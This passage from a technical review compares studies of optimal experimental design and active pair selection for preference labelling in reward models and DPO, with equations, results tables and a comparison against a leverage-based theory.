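Shen and colleagues take prompts from the same dataset but use existing reward models to label the comparisons. They test eight selection rules on three language models, with five runs each. In each round they draw 500 prompts with ten responses each and form 20,000 candidate pairs, and each rule picks between 125 and 1,000 of them. The reward model is a small neural network with 64 features in its last layer. The two D-optimal rules rank responses most accurately and are best at picking a good response out of 500. They also vary less between runs than the alternatives, and they do better with small batches and frequent retraining. These results, too, are plotted as curves, with no estimate of the number of labels saved.

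Their D-optimal rule is a shortcut. It starts from a design that includes every candidate, calculates how fast the log determinant changes with each pair's weight, and takes the pairs with the highest rates. For a pair z, this rate is

σ′(z·θ̂) zᵀH⁻¹z,

where H is the curvature-weighted sum of zzᵀ over all candidates. The rule therefore picks the pairs with the highest leverage under uniform sampling, adjusted for curvature.

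The rule does not update the leverages within a batch, so it can pick too many similar pairs. Suppose 1% of the pairs point in one direction and the rest in another. The 20,000 candidates then include about 200 rare pairs, and the rule would fill a batch of 125 entirely with them, whereas a G-optimal design would give them half the labels. Shen and colleagues also describe a variant that draws pairs at random in proportion to the rates, which would split the labels almost evenly between the two directions.

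Another rule, which maximises the determinant of the sum of zzᵀ without the curvature, did worse than the D-optimal rules. This fits the theory that long difference vectors are less useful when labellers nearly always agree.

Two methods preceded these studies. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, computed D-optimal designs before collecting labels and evaluated them by their ranking error. Kveton and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that uniform selection is competitive when the features cover the space almost evenly. The other method is APO, an adaptive rule from Das and colleagues (2024). Zhao and Jun, like Kveton and colleagues, report that their new methods outperform APO, but Kveton and colleagues tested a version of it that leaves out the curvature.

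### Worst-pair error

Kveton and colleagues measure worst-pair error as well as average error. They build 65,536 pairs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled images. Each pair is represented by the difference between the 384-feature vectors of an image from a chosen class and an image from outside it. A logistic model generates one simulated preference for each pair. They fit DPO to all 65,536 preferences to get the target θ*, then use each selection rule to estimate θ* from at most 32,768 preferences.

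The online rule ADPO never has a higher worst-pair error than uniform selection. At larger budgets, it also has a lower average error and ranks more pairs correctly. A second version, ADPO⁺, performs better than ADPO. With fewer than 8,192 labels, it matches the worst-pair error of uniform selection with 32,768. The trends are the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes.

However, ADPO⁺ selects from pairs that already have labels and uses those labels to improve its selection. It saves training computation rather than labelling costs, so a developer who has yet to buy labels can't count on a fourfold saving. Error is also measured against θ*, which comes from the same labels, so any rule that uses the whole pool ends with zero error. Some error would remain if the target were the true reward.

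The gains are less clear on language-model data. Kveton and colleagues test Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 models on 5,000 prompts from the Nectar preference dataset, each with two responses and 4,096 features. ADPO⁺ gives the lowest log-loss and the widest margins between preferred and rejected responses. At larger budgets, ADPO is among the best three of the five methods. No method is clearly ahead in accuracy, which Kveton and colleagues suggest may be because many responses are of similar quality.

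### Designs that solve for the weights

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, compute optimal weights before collecting any labels, to learn a user's taste in generated images. The user picks one of four images at a time, and the choice is modelled by extending the Bradley–Terry model to four options. Each image comes from a text prompt that grows in six steps, and the design sets the probabilities with which four prompt generators add words. The design minimises an average error and treats all four images as equally likely to win, much like a Bradley–Terry design that assumes θ* = 0.

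In the main test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini simulates the user for ten styles, such as noir and watercolour. With designed questions, the fitted reward predicts about 60% of held-out choices after anywhere from 10 to 50 rounds of six choices each, compared with 25% for guessing. With random questions, accuracy falls with fewer rounds, so the design helps most when labels are scarce. These results are for the heaviest of the four penalties tested on the length of θ. In a separate simulation with known linear tastes, designed questions also recover the weights more accurately than random ones.

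In a further experiment, language models write the prompts freely. The determinant of the information matrix rises during training, which shows that the optimisation works but does not show that the reward estimate improves.

Zhao and Jun solve for weights in rounds, updating them as labels arrive. Their simulated pool has 100 pairs and 15 features. In sixty pairs, the rewards differ by at least 0.61, while the other forty are near ties that differ by less than 0.1. They measure the share of pairs whose predicted difference is larger than its estimated uncertainty. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, their design has a higher share than random selection and the four other rules. Uncertainty sampling does much worse than the rest because it uses most of its labels on the near ties, which share a single direction apart from their small reward differences, and so covers other directions poorly.

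### Active selection in online training

Oh and colleagues test active selection while a language model is learning. At each step, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge model labels some of the pairs, and DPO updates the model. One version picks the pairs at random. The active version keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which DPO computes from the model's own probabilities.

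The tests cover harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 training examples for each. The four models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the judges range from a small reward model, DeBERTa, to GPT-5. Oh and colleagues run every combination three times. They report the win rate against the model before DPO and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

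Random selection has the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It leads by 3 to 19 percentage points in all six combinations that use a judge from the GPT-5 family. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations over the three runs.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Benchmark change, random (points) | Benchmark change, active (points) |
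|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 0.48 ± 0.30 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | 0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 62.3 ± 1.3 | 64.3 ± 2.3 | 0.56 ± 0.68 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | 1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

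The benchmarks are necessary because a broken model can still have a high win rate. In one example with Gemma-2B and the safety judge Beaver, the win rate rose above 70% even though the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero.

According to Oh and colleagues, one benefit of active selection is that it seems to prevent such collapses in Gemma-2B, a relatively weak model. On the harmlessness task with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B loses 9.55 benchmark points on average under random selection and none under active selection. The large standard deviation suggests that a single run caused the loss. One run losing 28 points and two losing almost nothing would produce these figures, so the difference could be due to chance.

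The results on other tasks are mixed. Random selection causes an average loss of more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations, and active selection does so in three. Those three are all on the instruction task, and in one of them, Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, random selection causes no loss.

Active selection is also slower than random selection. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model takes 181 seconds on an H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The difference matters less when people supply the labels, because their time may cost far more than three minutes of computation.

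The study is limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters, prompts from two datasets, and one active rule. That rule prioritizes pairs with a large estimated reward difference, whose labels are the most predictable, while a design that accounts for curvature gives such pairs less weight. Similar rules did worse than D-optimal selection in experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Kveton and colleagues. An optimal design might therefore do better than the rule Oh and colleagues tested.

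A design may also help little in this setting because the win rate is an average over prompts and DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, so a large error on a rare pair has little effect. Oh and colleagues also suggest that the current model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. They do not test this explanation, but it would apply to designs too.

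The benefit of active selection can also depend on how a reward model estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random versions of several methods. Active selection significantly improved preference predictions for ensembles of networks, a Laplace approximation and a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It did not help with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, and it matched random selection with the paper's own method.

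### How the results compare with the theory

The factor K/d describes worst-pair variance when labellers can judge the same pair repeatedly. Most of the experiments differ from this setting in at least one way.

| Experiment | Pool and budget | Repeated labels on a pair? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun, human data | Pool size not reported, batches of 50 | No | Average |
| Zhao and Jun, simulation | 100 pairs, up to 20,000 labels | Yes | Share of pairs with a clear sign |
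| Shen and colleagues | 20,000 candidates for 125 to 1,000 labels per round | Not within a round | Average |
| Kveton and colleagues, images | 65,536 pairs, up to 32,768 labels | No | Worst pair and average |
| Kveton and colleagues, text | 5,000 pairs | No | Average |
| Schacht and colleagues | Newly generated prompts, 60 to 300 choices | Possible | Average |
| Oh and colleagues | New responses at each step | No | Average |

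None of these experiments reports leverages or the G-efficiency of uniform sampling, so they don't show whether the measured savings follow K/d. However, the published sizes limit the possible values of K/d for some pools.

In the text experiment by Kveton and colleagues, K/d is at most N/d, which is only 1.22. This fits the unclear results for accuracy. The comparison is rough because using K/d assumes many labels per feature, and here even labeling every pair gives barely more labels than features.

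The range of possible K/d values is much wider for Shen and colleagues. With 500 prompts, ten responses per prompt and 64 features, K/d could be as high as about 70, but it would be only about 2 if the pair feature vectors were normally distributed. K/d can also change from round to round because each retraining changes the network's features. In Zhao and Jun's simulated pool, the way they generate pairs implies a K/d of about 3.

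The image experiment is the hardest to explain. A Gaussian pool with 65,536 pairs and 384 features would have a K/d of at most about 1.4, yet ADPO⁺ needs less than a quarter of the labels that uniform selection needs. The image pool may contain a few pairs with very unusual features, which would make K/d much larger. The saving could also come from the curvature or from the existing labels that ADPO⁺ uses. Computing the leverages of the pairs would show whether unusual pairs are the reason.
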